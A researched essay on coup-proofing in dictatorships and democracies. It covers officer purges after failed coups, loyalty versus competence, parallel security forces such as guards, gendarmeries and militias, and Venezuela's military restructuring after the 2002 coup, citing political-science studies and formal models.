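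Scholars disagree on what counts as a purge. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some require jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Requiring jail or death would exclude a ruler such as Cameroon's Paul Biya, who repeatedly dismissed rivals without violence. Baturo and Olar warn that existing work may lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles. Researchers who use the wider definition could therefore mistake normal turnover for evidence of a power grab.

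Leaders who purge once tend to purge again. Among leaders who had purged at least once, the average chance of a purge in a given year was above 25 percent. But only about half of those who purged more than seven times ran regimes that other scholars class as personalist. A ruler can remove officers for years without concentrating power in his own hands, and he may even have to keep removing them because he has failed to concentrate it.

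### After a failed coup

A failed coup also gives a ruler an opportunity to purge officers. The plotters have exposed themselves, and officers who stayed out have seen an attempt fail. *The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin) adds that a failed coup frightens insiders who had no part in it. They could have lost their positions to the plotters, so they may accept measures that protect the ruler even when those measures reduce their own influence.

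A visible purge can provoke a coup attempt, but a leader who survives it can then carry out a much larger purge, as happened in Algeria in 1967. Houari Boumédiène had taken power two years earlier with the help of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who then gained control over the military. On 10 December, Boumédiène reassigned or dismissed five members of the ruling council, including Zbiri's deputy. Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital within days, but loyal police and air force units stopped them. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff, took personal command of the armed forces and put loyal men in key defence ministry posts.

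In Sierra Leone, John Bangura led the revolt that allowed Siaka Stevens to take office in 1968, and Stevens made him force commander. But Bangura, a Temne, grew uneasy as Stevens filled the state with members of his own ethnic group, the Limba, and in 1971 he attempted a coup. After it failed, Stevens purged Temne officers and gave command of the army to Joseph Momoh, a Limba who had shown his loyalty by passing Stevens intelligence during the attempt.

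Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 to see whether such cases are typical. They measured personalization, the shift of control from a ruling group to one person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the scale's eight components concern the security forces: the ruler's personal control over them, a paramilitary force loyal to him, promotion for loyalty, and purges. The other four concern the ruling party and appointments to high office.

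In years without a coup attempt, the score rose by an average of 0.009. When a ruler survived a coup, it rose by 0.06. In a model of the three years on either side of a failed coup, the score rose 36 percent within two years, from 0.366 to 0.497. Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the whole of the 2000s, when he faced no coup attempt. The long-run effect was weaker. With control variables, it was between 0.04 and 0.06 and at best marginally significant, so other rulers may catch up or survivors may lose some of their gains.

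These comparisons could mislead if rulers who face coups were already personalizing faster than others. Timoneda and colleagues therefore compared 23 rulers' tenures that included a failed coup with a synthetic control, a mix of other tenures that an algorithm picked and weighted to match the earlier path of the 23. The mix came from 39 tenures that included a successful coup but no failed one, on the reasoning that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. The researchers gave these tenures a made-up date for a failed coup. The two groups moved together before that date, but a year afterwards the rulers who had survived real coups scored 0.06 higher.

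This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but 23 cases are not many. Plotters eventually overthrew the rulers in the comparison pool, so those rulers may have been weaker than the survivors in ways the earlier scores did not capture. The strength that lets a ruler survive a coup may also let him take control of appointments afterwards.

*Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* reports two placebo tests of whether any violent shock would have the same effect as a failed coup. Personalization fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and recovered only slowly. It fell slightly after civil wars began, then returned to its earlier level. The results suggest that a failed coup does more than give rulers a pretext, since an attempt on their lives should also have provided one. A plausible explanation is that failed coups expose disloyal insiders.

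The tests are less useful for showing which came first. In the appendix, failed coups precede the rise in personalization, not the reverse, but personalization is scored only once a year. Yearly scores cannot show the order of events as close together as Boumédiène's dismissals and Zbiri's coup in Algeria, which were at most five days apart. Some failed coups may have been reactions to a purge the ruler had already begun.

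Purges count toward the score, so a ruler who merely arrests the plotters will raise it. Leaving purges out of the security components reduced the effect from 0.128 to 0.083 on one list of coups and from 0.090 to 0.073 on another. The remaining components include promotion for loyalty, which has the largest coefficient of any component, 0.160 or 0.235 depending on the list. But it has three levels in the data and the others have two. Unless the researchers rescaled it, its coefficient is not directly comparable with the 0.076 and 0.160 for purges. The safer conclusion is that rulers both remove officers and change how they promote the rest.

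The study covers dictatorships, so it can only suggest what to expect of elected presidents such as those who dismissed officers in Venezuela after 2002 and in Turkey after 2016.

### Removing the people who helped

A ruler who takes power in a coup owes his position to people who have just shown that they will overthrow a government. Goldring and Matthews studied which of them he removes, using data on 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and revolutionary councils, that took power by coup between 1948 and 2000. They counted a member as purged only if the ruler expelled him from the ruling body and he lost all his other powerful posts at the same time.

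By that measure, rulers purged 31 of the 289. Among members with a background in the armed forces or security services, they purged 14 of the 82 who had been leading plotters, or 17 percent, but only 4 of the other 114, or 3.5 percent. They purged civilians who had not been leading plotters almost as often as leading plotters with such a background, removing 12 of 84, or 14 percent. Goldring and Matthews's explanation is that rulers need armed colleagues to help them deal with protests and foreign enemies, so they can spare civilians more easily and will risk removing an officer mainly when he has already proved dangerous.

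After Chile's 1973 coup, Augusto Pinochet shared power in a junta with the heads of the other services. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, objected as Pinochet gathered power for himself, and there were rumours of a plot to install Leigh as president. Pinochet demanded Leigh's resignation. When Leigh refused, Pinochet expelled him from both the junta and the air force, which cut him off from his men.

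The figures describe an association in a sample that the researchers chose for variety and available sources, not at random. With only four purges among the other armed members, a few different coding decisions would change the ratio considerably. Adding forced resignations, for example, raises their rate from 3.5 to 6.1 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for the armed plotters. Most of the armed plotters, 68 of 82, were never purged. *To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews 2023), by the same two researchers, found that dictators are more likely to purge members of the first generation of a regime's elite, who can bargain from a position of strength.

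The officers a ruler purges need not be disloyal. He may have more to fear from a capable friend with his own following than from a resentful officer whom nobody would follow. The longer he keeps removing such friends, the more of his remaining officers will owe their careers to him.

### Loyalty against competence

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) formally models the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a ruler appoints a close subordinate whom plotters may try to win over. A competent subordinate is dangerous because he can better judge which plotters are likely to win, and so when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre one is safer staying loyal because he cannot make that judgment. Weak rulers in particular may therefore prefer mediocre subordinates.

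A simplified version, much cruder than their full model, shows the central trade-off. Let s be the share of plots that would succeed with the subordinate's help, and q the probability that he judges a given plot correctly. When a plot looks promising to him, the chance that it really would succeed is

P = sq / [sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)].

He betrays the ruler if

P × R − (1 − P) × L > w,

where R is what he gains from joining a successful plot, L is what he loses by joining a failed one, and w is what loyal service is worth to him. In words, he changes sides when the expected gain from betrayal exceeds the value of staying. Because P rises with q, better judgment makes betrayal more attractive whenever a plot looks good.

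Suppose one plot in five would succeed, R and L are both 10, and w is 2. The subordinate will join a plot only if he thinks it has more than a 60 percent chance of success. If he judges plots correctly 60 percent of the time, even one that looks promising to him has only a 27 percent chance, so he stays loyal. If he judges them correctly 90 percent of the time, a promising plot has a 69 percent chance, so he joins.

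To keep a subordinate loyal, a ruler can offer more pay and privileges or threaten harsher punishment. Egorov and Sonin point out that rewards work only if the subordinate trusts the ruler to keep his promises, and that only a ruler who survives the betrayal can punish the traitor.

This is compatible with Quinlivan's argument that training makes officers less likely to attempt a coup, although the two seem to conflict. An officer with good judgment turns down hopeless plots and joins promising ones, so he is dangerous mainly to a weak ruler. He would judge an order to close a parliament in the same way, by its chance of success. In the model, competence means skill in judging plots, but a general may be good at that and bad at commanding a division, or the reverse.

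The evidence does not suggest that purges make security forces more obedient. According to *Purging Militaries*, loyal appointees might use violence more readily because their fate depends on the ruler's, or purges might break up working relationships, create resentment and leave the forces less able and willing to act. The paper compares how many civilians governments killed in 108 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. Governments that had removed more than 100 officers in a single purge within the previous five years killed fewer civilians. Purges of top officers, violent purges and purges in general made no significant difference.

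The paper concludes that large purges reduce the severity of repression, and that middle- and lower-ranking officers matter most, since they make up the majority of victims in large purges. This fits the events in Seoul in 2024, where the units held back but most of the top commanders did not. However, a regression of this kind cannot show why fewer people died. A ruler who has just removed hundreds of officers may have less need to kill because the purge has frightened his opponents. The finding also may not extend to seizures of power, since a soldier who would not shoot into a crowd might still lock the doors of an assembly.

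### Loyal appointees in Brazil and China

João Goulart, who became president of Brazil in 1961, relied on sympathetic officers in important commands. One was Amaury Kruel, a friend and former war minister of his who commanded the Second Army in São Paulo. On 31 March 1964, troops in the state of Minas Gerais set out for Rio de Janeiro to overthrow Goulart. Kruel asked him to break with the left-wing labour leaders who supported him. Goulart refused, and Kruel joined the coup that night. Troops sent from Rio to stop the rebel column also joined it. Goulart was soon in exile, and the military ruled Brazil until 1985.

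Kruel's friendship with the president was real but conditional. Many officers feared communism, and the government's lenient treatment of a sailors' mutiny in late March had convinced some of them that Goulart was undermining military discipline. Once Kruel had to choose between his friend and what most of his fellow officers wanted, he had much to lose by staying loyal. A ruler who appoints an officer in quiet times learns little about how that officer will choose under such pressure. Goulart was also defending a lawful government, and a ruler who was breaking the law would have been asking even more of his friends.

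China's leader, Xi Jinping, has had far more control over his army than Goulart had, and he too has turned against men he promoted. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and he chose its other six members in 2022 at the start of his third term. Li Shangfu became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political work in the military. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and one other member of the original seven.

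Zhang's removal was the most surprising, because his father and Xi's had served together in the civil war and Xi had kept him on in 2022 past the usual retirement age. His case shows that long acquaintance and a ruler's personal choice do not guarantee trust.

The authorities cite corruption and serious violations of discipline and law. *Purging Militaries* uses Xi as an example of a ruler who can present a purge as punishment for crimes even when he clearly intends to consolidate personal power. The charges may still be true. When many senior officers take bribes, a ruler can choose which ones to prosecute, so the same case can be both honest law enforcement and a political purge.

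Xi's ability to remove such senior men without any visible resistance suggests that he had little fear of a coup, as Sudduth's model would predict, but not that he had found officers he trusted. Promotion gives a loyal officer subordinates and favours to hand out, which he could use to become a rival. He also knows what happened to his predecessor and sees others being purged, so he has reason to wonder how long his own position will last.

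### The dismissals of senior American officers

The president of the United States has lawful authority to replace his top commanders, and earlier presidents have done so. In February 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On the same day his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was replacing the head of the navy, the deputy head of the air force and the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Further dismissals followed in 2025 and 2026.

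Hegseth said the new leadership would focus on deterring, fighting and winning wars. Before taking office, he had argued that the military should remove generals who promoted diversity programmes. He also considered the senior ranks too large, and in May 2025 he ordered the number of active-duty four-star posts cut by at least a fifth. He said the lawyers were not well suited to the job and that he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

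Critics see the dismissals as an attempt to make the armed forces personally loyal to Trump. After the February firings, five former defence secretaries, including Jim Mattis from Trump's first administration, wrote to Congress asking for hearings. They said the firings raised questions about whether the administration wanted to politicize the military and remove legal limits on the president's power. Many critics worried most about the removal of the military lawyers, because they advise commanders on whether an order is legal.

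The removals were a purge if Hegseth made them because he doubted that the officers would obey Trump, but not if he made them for poor performance or to shrink the senior ranks. Removing officers out of opposition to diversity programmes falls somewhere in between. An elected government is entitled to generals who will carry out its policies, but under Sudduth's coding rules, removal over a policy disagreement would count as political. Those rules were written for dictatorships, where nobody can vote the ruler out, and applying them here would classify many ordinary changes of command as purges.

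The number of dismissals doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would be large under either one. It would be more useful to know whether the Pentagon set out its standards beforehand and applied them evenly. If performance was the reason, officers with similar records should have been treated alike whatever their politics, and the written evaluations of those removed should show problems from before the decision. If the aim was a smaller officer corps, many of the posts should have been eliminated. Brown's post was refilled by Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general who had held none of the posts that the law normally requires of a chairman, so Trump had to waive the requirement. That choice is consistent with a preference for a particular person, but a president might also have good reasons to want an outsider.

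Evidence of a loyalty test would be more telling. Investigators could find out whether interviewers asked candidates about the 2020 election or their personal support for Trump, and whether officials struck names from promotion lists over their answers. They could also check whether dismissals tended to follow legal objections. Firing an officer a week after he advised against an order would be stronger evidence than firing him after a failed weapons programme. Congress can request evaluations, promotion lists and legal advice, and can question dismissed officers under oath.

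The conduct of the replacements would be the most direct evidence, but it may come too late to be useful. An officer can spend years in a senior post without receiving a plainly illegal order, and until he does, his superiors and their critics can only guess whether he would obey one.

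## Building parallel security forces

A ruler who has purged his officers cannot be sure their replacements will obey him, but he can reduce his dependence on them by building a parallel force. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It records how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. These features largely determine whether the force can counterbalance the army.

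Who commands a parallel force matters because conspirators inside the army can use its hierarchy. A chief of staff who joins a plot can order regiments to stay in barracks, but he cannot order a guard that reports to the president's office to do the same. This separation also lets a ruler send armed people to a parliament without asking the general staff, whose members might advise against it, as Sutarto did in Indonesia.

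Separate recruitment and pay give a force's members interests of their own. Men who never trained with army officers have fewer friends among them, so a plotter in the army has nobody obvious to approach. Good pay gives them something to lose if the ruler falls. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell, 2014) describes how Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone for 17 years, gave his Internal Security Unit Cuban advisers, modern weapons and financial rewards. Stevens eventually disarmed the regular army.

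The force also needs garrisons that block the way to the capital, like those of the Saudi National Guard, and weapons that can stop army units. Powell uses a measure of coup-proofing that counts only ground forces capable of deterring a coup, mostly presidential guards and gendarmeries.

### Guards, militarized police, militias and secret police

A presidential guard is already at the palace when plotters arrive. In the first hours it can hold the gates, get the ruler to a transmitter and force the plotters to fight in public. It is usually too small to retake the rest of the city. Its size also limits its use in a ruler's own seizure of power, because sending the guard to occupy parliament leaves him less protected.

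Militarized police are probably the most useful force for the decisive step in a seizure of power. They have vehicles, barracks and daily practice in blocking roads and controlling crowds. Keeping people out of a building is ordinary police work, so an order to do it may seem less unusual to them than to an infantry battalion. When junior airmen seized Kenya's radio station in August 1982, President Daniel arap Moi's paramilitary General Service Unit helped loyal soldiers put down the revolt. Turkey's government took its gendarmerie out of the military's chain of command after the 2016 coup attempt.

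Militias give a ruler large numbers of supporters, but many members live at home and have other jobs, so few will be armed and assembled when a coup begins, and rifles are little use against tanks. They can still fill the streets around a palace, so that soldiers must either stop or shoot. When the ruler himself moves to seize power, they can threaten legislators or break up protests over the following weeks. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013), which introduces a database of pro-government militias, distinguishes informal groups from semi-official ones. A ruler can more easily deny responsibility for an informal group, but he presumably has less control over it. Venezuela has an official militia, which Hugo Chávez built up after the 2002 coup.

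Secret police do most of their work before a coup starts, by finding and arresting the plotters. Once armoured columns are moving, lightly armed agents can do little. If the ruler is the one seizing power, they can supply the names and addresses of people to detain. It is less clear that secret police make a regime more violent. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, write that recent studies of security institutions give only mixed support to the common view that secret police are associated with more abuse.

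### Why parallel forces resist coups

Quinlivan studied only regimes that had survived. De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she also examined failures and built her dataset from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with other security forces. She also found that military strength correlates only weakly with counterbalancing and with coup success, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book. These weak correlations make it less likely that the result arises because rulers with weak armies are also the ones who build other forces.

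A parallel force could defeat a coup in two ways. It could make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet, whereas generals in a single army can meet without arousing suspicion. It could also give some armed people a reason to fight the plotters. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that the second mechanism was much more prominent than the first.

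A parallel force has reason to resist a coup because the plotters cannot credibly promise to preserve it. Suppose they tell the commander of the presidential guard that he and his men will keep their positions. Once in power, the plotters would be sharing the capital with an armed unit that the old ruler had built and might call on to restore him, so their safest course would be to disband it. They may mean the promise when they make it and still have good reason to break it a month later. A commander who sees this will fight to protect his own future, even if he has little affection for the ruler.

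The guard's resistance also changes what other soldiers expect. Singh and De Bruin both write that well-coordinated plotters may need only to announce that they have taken power. Soldiers who know that the guard has a reason to fight will be slower to believe them. A small force may make the rest of the army wait by holding out for a few hours.

De Bruin used the 16 cases to study how counterbalancing works, so the 12 failures do not show how often it succeeds. Motives are also hard to establish afterwards. Guards who saved a ruler are likely to say they acted out of loyalty, since this sounds better than fear of losing their jobs. That bias would tend to hide her mechanism, so her finding is somewhat more credible. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg thinks she explains her theory well but would have liked a more game-theoretic treatment. A formal version would have to explain, for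 example, why plotters cannot buy off a guard with money in advance.

Powell and De Bruin both found that coups fail more often against rulers who counterbalance the military with parallel security forces. Powell, in the earlier study, also reported that stronger parallel forces reduced the number of coup attempts, but De Bruin did not find this effect. They measured counterbalancing differently, and De Bruin's data include details of each force that allow her to exclude those unable to act against a coup.

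### The first year of a new force

De Bruin also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Army officers may resent the loss of money and status, and they have an incentive to act before the new force is ready.

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, created a presidential guard. Army officers overthrew him in February 1966 to preserve their status, and *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (De Bruin 2020) calls his experience a cautionary tale. It compares Ghana with three other countries whose rulers built new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their rulers stayed in power. Mali developed a popular militia, and officers overthrew its president in 1968. These are only four countries, and they differed in many other ways. Cuba's Fidel Castro, for instance, had come to power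 with his own army.

The wider data only partly fit the comparison. When De Bruin separated new forces by type, creating a popular militia or intelligence service raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while creating a presidential guard or militarized police force had no statistically significant effect. Nkrumah's guard may be an exception among guards, or guards may raise the risk but too few rulers created one in the period for the effect to be detectable.

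Fear of a coup could explain the whole pattern. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a new force, and the plotters may then go ahead with their plan anyway. De Bruin believes that new forces provoke coup attempts, but she acknowledges that she cannot rule out the alternative empirically. The differences between types of force give her explanation some support, because a frightened ruler would presumably build guards at least as readily as militias. This argument does not apply to intelligence services, which a ruler who suspects a plot has an obvious reason to create.

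Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, which gives him a 2.5 percent chance of losing power. A new guard lowers the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. His risk rises to 3 percent that year and falls to 1.5 percent in every later year. Over the first two years combined, his risk is about 4.5 percent with the guard and 4.9 percent without it.

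A ruler who plans to close a parliament therefore has reason to start early, so that the dangerous year is over and the force has recruited and trained its people before the closure. The months after a failed coup may be the best time to begin, because the officers most likely to object are in prison or afraid of going there. New forces of this kind may account for part of the rise in personalization that Timoneda and colleagues found after failed coups.

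### Weaker armies and civil wars

*Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) argues that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular army and makes it harder for units to coordinate. The obstacles that prevent officers from planning a coup together also prevent them from planning a battle. Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* cites a finding by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt that heavily coup-proofed armies suffer more casualties relative to their opponents.

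Muammar Gaddafi forbade the Libyan army to form division-level commands in peacetime. When it fought Chad in the 1980s, officers had to improvise them in the field, and the Libyans lost to an enemy with far less advanced weapons. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, President Mobutu Sese Seko had a presidential division, a civil guard and a gendarmerie with better training and resources than the army. He refused to send them to fight rebels and invaders, which made sense for his own safety because they could not protect him while they were at the front. Zaire's air force accidentally bombed the country's own ground troops.

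A weak army may tempt rebels. Powell used data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000 to test whether countries with more forces capable of deterring a coup also had more civil conflicts, which he defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year. With other factors at their median values, his model gave these yearly probabilities of a new conflict:

| Forces able to deter a coup | Chance of a new conflict in a year |
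|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

These figures come from an estimate that each additional force multiplies the odds of conflict by about 1.7, but the standard errors allow anything from roughly no effect to a tripling. The direction of causation is uncertain here too. Powell controlled for conflict in the previous year, but a ruler who expects a rebellion next year may create a gendarmerie to meet it. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, found that authoritarian rulers were more likely to face an insurgency when they had extensive parallel forces and faced a high risk of a coup. This suggests that the rulers in greatest danger from their officers are also the most willing to leave the army weak.

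De Bruin studied a different route to civil war, one that starts with a coup attempt. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but the risk is greater when the ruler has an armed counterweight to the military, because plotters who meet resistance may keep fighting. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

Mali's 2012 coup is ambiguous evidence on whether counterbalancing works. According to Powell, alongside its army of 7,300, Mali had 4,800 paramilitaries led by a presidential guard known as the Red Berets. Soldiers accused President Amadou Toumani Touré of prolonging a war against rebels to stay in power, and overthrew him in March. The Red Berets later attempted a counter-coup and failed. Powell treats the two decades without a coup before 2012 as a sign that the arrangement had worked. But Mali was also a democracy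 in those years, which could explain the absence of coups equally well, and the guard did not stop the 2012 coup.

A ruler whose main concern is a parliament loses little if the army is weaker, since the army will then find it harder to stop his guard. The army's resentment could matter more, because a ruler who gives money and prestige to a rival force may lose the support of soldiers who, like Tunisia's, would have obeyed him for very little in return.

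### The guardianship dilemma

Parallel forces are one response to the guardianship dilemma, but a guard strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum and took power. The army's leaders endorsed the coup, saying they wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between the forces.

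McMahon and Slantchev use a formal model to support their claim that a strong enemy can make officers more loyal. A general commands an army of strength m. The ruler's own defences, such as paramilitary units, have strength d, and an enemy outside the government has strength T. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. (The full model also includes the general's competence and fixes d at 1.) A loyal general must beat the enemy to keep his current benefits, b. A general who attempts a coup must beat both the ruler and the enemy to gain full power, worth 1, and the attempt costs him c whatever happens. He stays loyal if

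m/(m + T) × [m/(m + d) − b] ≤ c.

The left-hand side shrinks as the enemy gets stronger, because a general gains little by seizing a state that he will probably lose. If m is 3, d is 1, b is 0.3 and c is 0.15, the left-hand side is 0.34 against an enemy of strength 1, and the general rebels. Against an enemy of strength 9, it is 0.11 and he stays loyal.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a combination of benefits and limits that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The dilemma returns when the general knows more than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly expects an enemy of strength 9 will give the army 3 units, and a general who knows the true figure is 1 will use them against him. To be safe in either case, the ruler would have to cut the army to about 1.3 units, which would reduce its chance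 against the larger enemy from 25 percent to 13 percent. An army may also have reasons to conceal what it knows, since officers and politicians often want different things, according to Appendix C of the paper.

Letting d vary shows why a parallel force can have the mixed effects that De Bruin found. If the ruler raises his defences from 1 to 4, the left-hand side against the small enemy falls from 0.34 to 0.10, and the general stays loyal. But if the new force also takes so much of the army's money and status that b falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the left-hand side rises to 0.25 and the general rebels. His chance of defeating the ruler is now 43 percent instead of 75, but he has less to lose.

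*When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani 2016) finds that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states. McMahon and Slantchev would expect this pattern, but the paper explains it differently, arguing that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

Paine questions a different part of the argument. McMahon and Slantchev count domestic movements as outside enemies too, and in their model a general who loses to one is left with nothing. Paine allows the army to step aside and live with the new regime. Let V be what the army gains if the ruler survives, W what it would receive under a new regime, p its chance of defeating the ruler's opponents, and g the fraction of W it would still get if it fought and lost. The condition in Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* amounts to saying that the army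 prefers fighting to stepping aside only if

V ≥ W × [(1 − g)/p + g].

Suppose that p is 0.8, g is 0.5 and V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the opponents are moderates who would keep most officers in their posts, W might be 0.6. The army then fights about a third of the time, and the ruler has a 26 percent chance of surviving. If the opponents are radicals who would destroy the officer corps, W might be 0.1. The army then fights 89 percent of the time, and the ruler's chance of surviving is 71 percent.

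The ruler could instead rely on a less capable force with personal ties to him, whose members expect nothing from a new regime and so never step aside. If this force wins half its fights, it serves him better than a competent army against the moderates but worse against the radicals. This simple comparison leaves out coups. In Paine's full model, which includes them, a ruler prefers a competent army only if the opposition is strong and the army would fare badly under opposition rule.

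McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning therefore applies best when defeat would ruin the general and the ruler can judge the danger accurately, as might happen in a foreign invasion. Paine's reasoning is more relevant when the army could expect to keep its place after a change of government, as it usually could if a parliament prevailed over the ruler.

A presidential guard is in a different position, because the next government may well disband it. De Bruin says her book covers traditional coups and not self-coups, but her mechanism suggests when a guard would help with a self-coup. If the ruler is about to be impeached, the guard's members have the same reason to shut parliament as to fight a coup. If he is secure and only wants more power, they will keep their privileges whether or not parliament stays open, and an illegal order mainly exposes them to prosecution.

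## Venezuela after the 2002 coup

Hugo Chávez led a failed coup as a lieutenant colonel in 1992 and was elected president of Venezuela six years later. In April 2002 his commanders turned against him during a dispute over the state oil company, PDVSA. He lost power for about 47 hours, from early on 12 April to early on 14 April. Over the next two decades, he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, rebuilt the security forces to make it much harder for officers to oust a president again.

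### The 47 hours

On 11 April, as a huge opposition march headed for the presidential palace, Chávez ordered the army to activate Plan Ávila, a plan for putting down serious disturbances in Caracas. When an earlier government used the plan against looters in 1989, soldiers killed at least 277 people. Caracas Chronicles' *The Untold Story of Venezuela's 2002 April Crisis* (2004), a detailed account by a critic of Chávez, reports that he needed the cooperation of two generals and that both refused. Manuel Rosendo, head of the unified command, was a friend who had once played baseball with him. Efraín Vásquez Velasco, the army commander, was on good terms with the government. Chávez's agents had spied on both men and judged them trustworthy.

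Fear of prosecution, as well as principle, may have influenced the officers. Caracas Chronicles notes that senior officers remembered the London arrest of Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet. On the day of the coup, the treaty creating the International Criminal Court received the last ratifications it needed.

Chávez then gave the order to a third general, Jorge García Carneiro, who sent about 20 tanks towards the palace. Vásquez Velasco called the tank commander and told him to turn back, and the commander obeyed. Gunfire near the palace killed 19 people that afternoon. It is still unclear who was responsible, but many officers blamed Chávez, and more than 50 denounced him in public. Early the next morning the country's highest-ranking officer, Lucas Rincón, announced that Chávez had resigned. The coup's leaders installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, as president.

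Carmona dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court, and he gave cabinet posts to two naval officers but no army officers. By 13 April army commanders were turning against him and crowds were demanding Chávez's return. Raúl Baduel, who commanded the paratroopers at Maracay, urged the presidential guard to act. The guard entered the palace through tunnels and retook it, and Baduel organized the operation that brought Chávez back.

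Chávez now knew much about his forces that their commanders would normally have hidden. The palace guard and the paratroopers had stayed loyal, while senior naval officers and military intelligence officials had joined the coup. The tank commander had shown that the army would follow its own chief over the president.

But the officers' conduct in April did not reliably predict their later loyalty. Baduel became army commander and then defence minister. He left that post in July 2007 and later that year opposed Chávez's plan to rewrite the constitution. A court jailed him for corruption, on charges he called political, and he died in custody in 2021. Rincón, who had announced Chávez's resignation, became defence minister within weeks of the coup.

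### Dismissals, promotions and a divided command

Chávez had begun to court the army before the coup. *Why the military still stands by Venezuela's beleaguered president*, a Reuters investigation (Ellsworth and Armas, 2019), begins its account in 1999, when a new constitution ended the legislature's oversight of senior promotions. Chávez also put troops to work on roads and schools under a $114 million programme that gave commanders large sums to spend. One retired general told Reuters that the programme taught officers that "real power doesn't lie in commanding troops, but rather in controlling money". Despite both measures, some officers refused Chávez's orders in April 2002.

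After the coup Chávez purged the top ranks, dismissing or retiring officers whose loyalty he doubted and choosing the commanders of key units himself, according to World Politics Review's *With Air Force Arrests, Venezuela's Maduro Puts Focus on Civil-Military Relations*. He could not rely on the courts to punish the others. In August 2002 the Supreme Court declined to try Vásquez Velasco and three other officers, but in 2004 Chávez's allies in the legislature enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32. An officer who refused an order after 2002 could expect to lose his career, and after 2004 he had less hope of protection from judges.

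Dismissing officers could also turn them into plotters. Carlos Molina, a vice admiral who took part in the coup, had held a national security post under Chávez for eight months before the president removed him. He told The Washington Post that he had been "a trusted man, but only relatively so".

The changes to the chain of command probably did more to prevent another coup. Chávez moved control of troops from the defence ministry to a new Strategic Operations Command, leaving the ministry in charge of budgets and weapons purchases. By 2019 the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, could not officially mobilize troops without the consent of an admiral who reported directly to Maduro. A plotter at the ministry therefore had to win over the new command as well, and if the minister refused an order, the president could send it through that command instead.

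Maduro, a civilian who succeeded Chávez in 2013, divided the forces further. In 2014 he created a command for each of the 23 states and the capital, with eight regional commands above them. Ellsworth and Armas report an estimate by former Venezuelan officers and the US military that the country had as many as 2,000 generals and admirals, more than ten times the number when Chávez took office, for about 150,000 troops. In the Andes region, six generals once oversaw roughly 13,000 troops, but by 2019 at least 20 oversaw as few as 3,000.

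A general with 150 soldiers cannot seize a capital, and he would have to approach many colleagues of equal rank to gather a useful force. He also owes his rank to the people who promoted him, and he might never have reached it in a smaller officer corps. Trinkunas (2021), in *Venezuela's Bolivarian Armed Force*, describes a similar incentive among lower ranks. Chávez gave senior non-commissioned officers the status and pay of regular officers and the chance to become one-star generals, and they have reason to fear that a new government would take these away.

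The government also made loyalty to the president explicit. Ruling-party slogans entered the barracks under Chávez, although the constitution bars the armed forces from political activism, as Crisis Group points out. Whitaker, in *Maduro's carrot and stick approach to managing relations with the Venezuelan military*, cites reports that candidates for promotion had to sign an oath of loyalty to Maduro and risked dismissal if they refused. Such an oath reveals little about private opinions, because disloyal officers can sign it too. But it makes officers show support publicly, so each sees only colleagues who appear loyal.

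### Ministries, companies and smuggling

Maduro had no military career, and Trinkunas argues that he had to give the armed forces more power than Chávez had given them. Active and former officers had held as many as half of his 32 cabinet posts by 2017, according to a Venezuelan monitoring group cited by Ellsworth and Armas. AS/COA's *The Role of the Venezuelan Military in Politics* reported that Maduro put all the ministries under Padrino's leadership in July 2016, a step some analysts likened to a soft military coup. Officers also ran food distribution, parts of the mining industry and eventually PDVSA.

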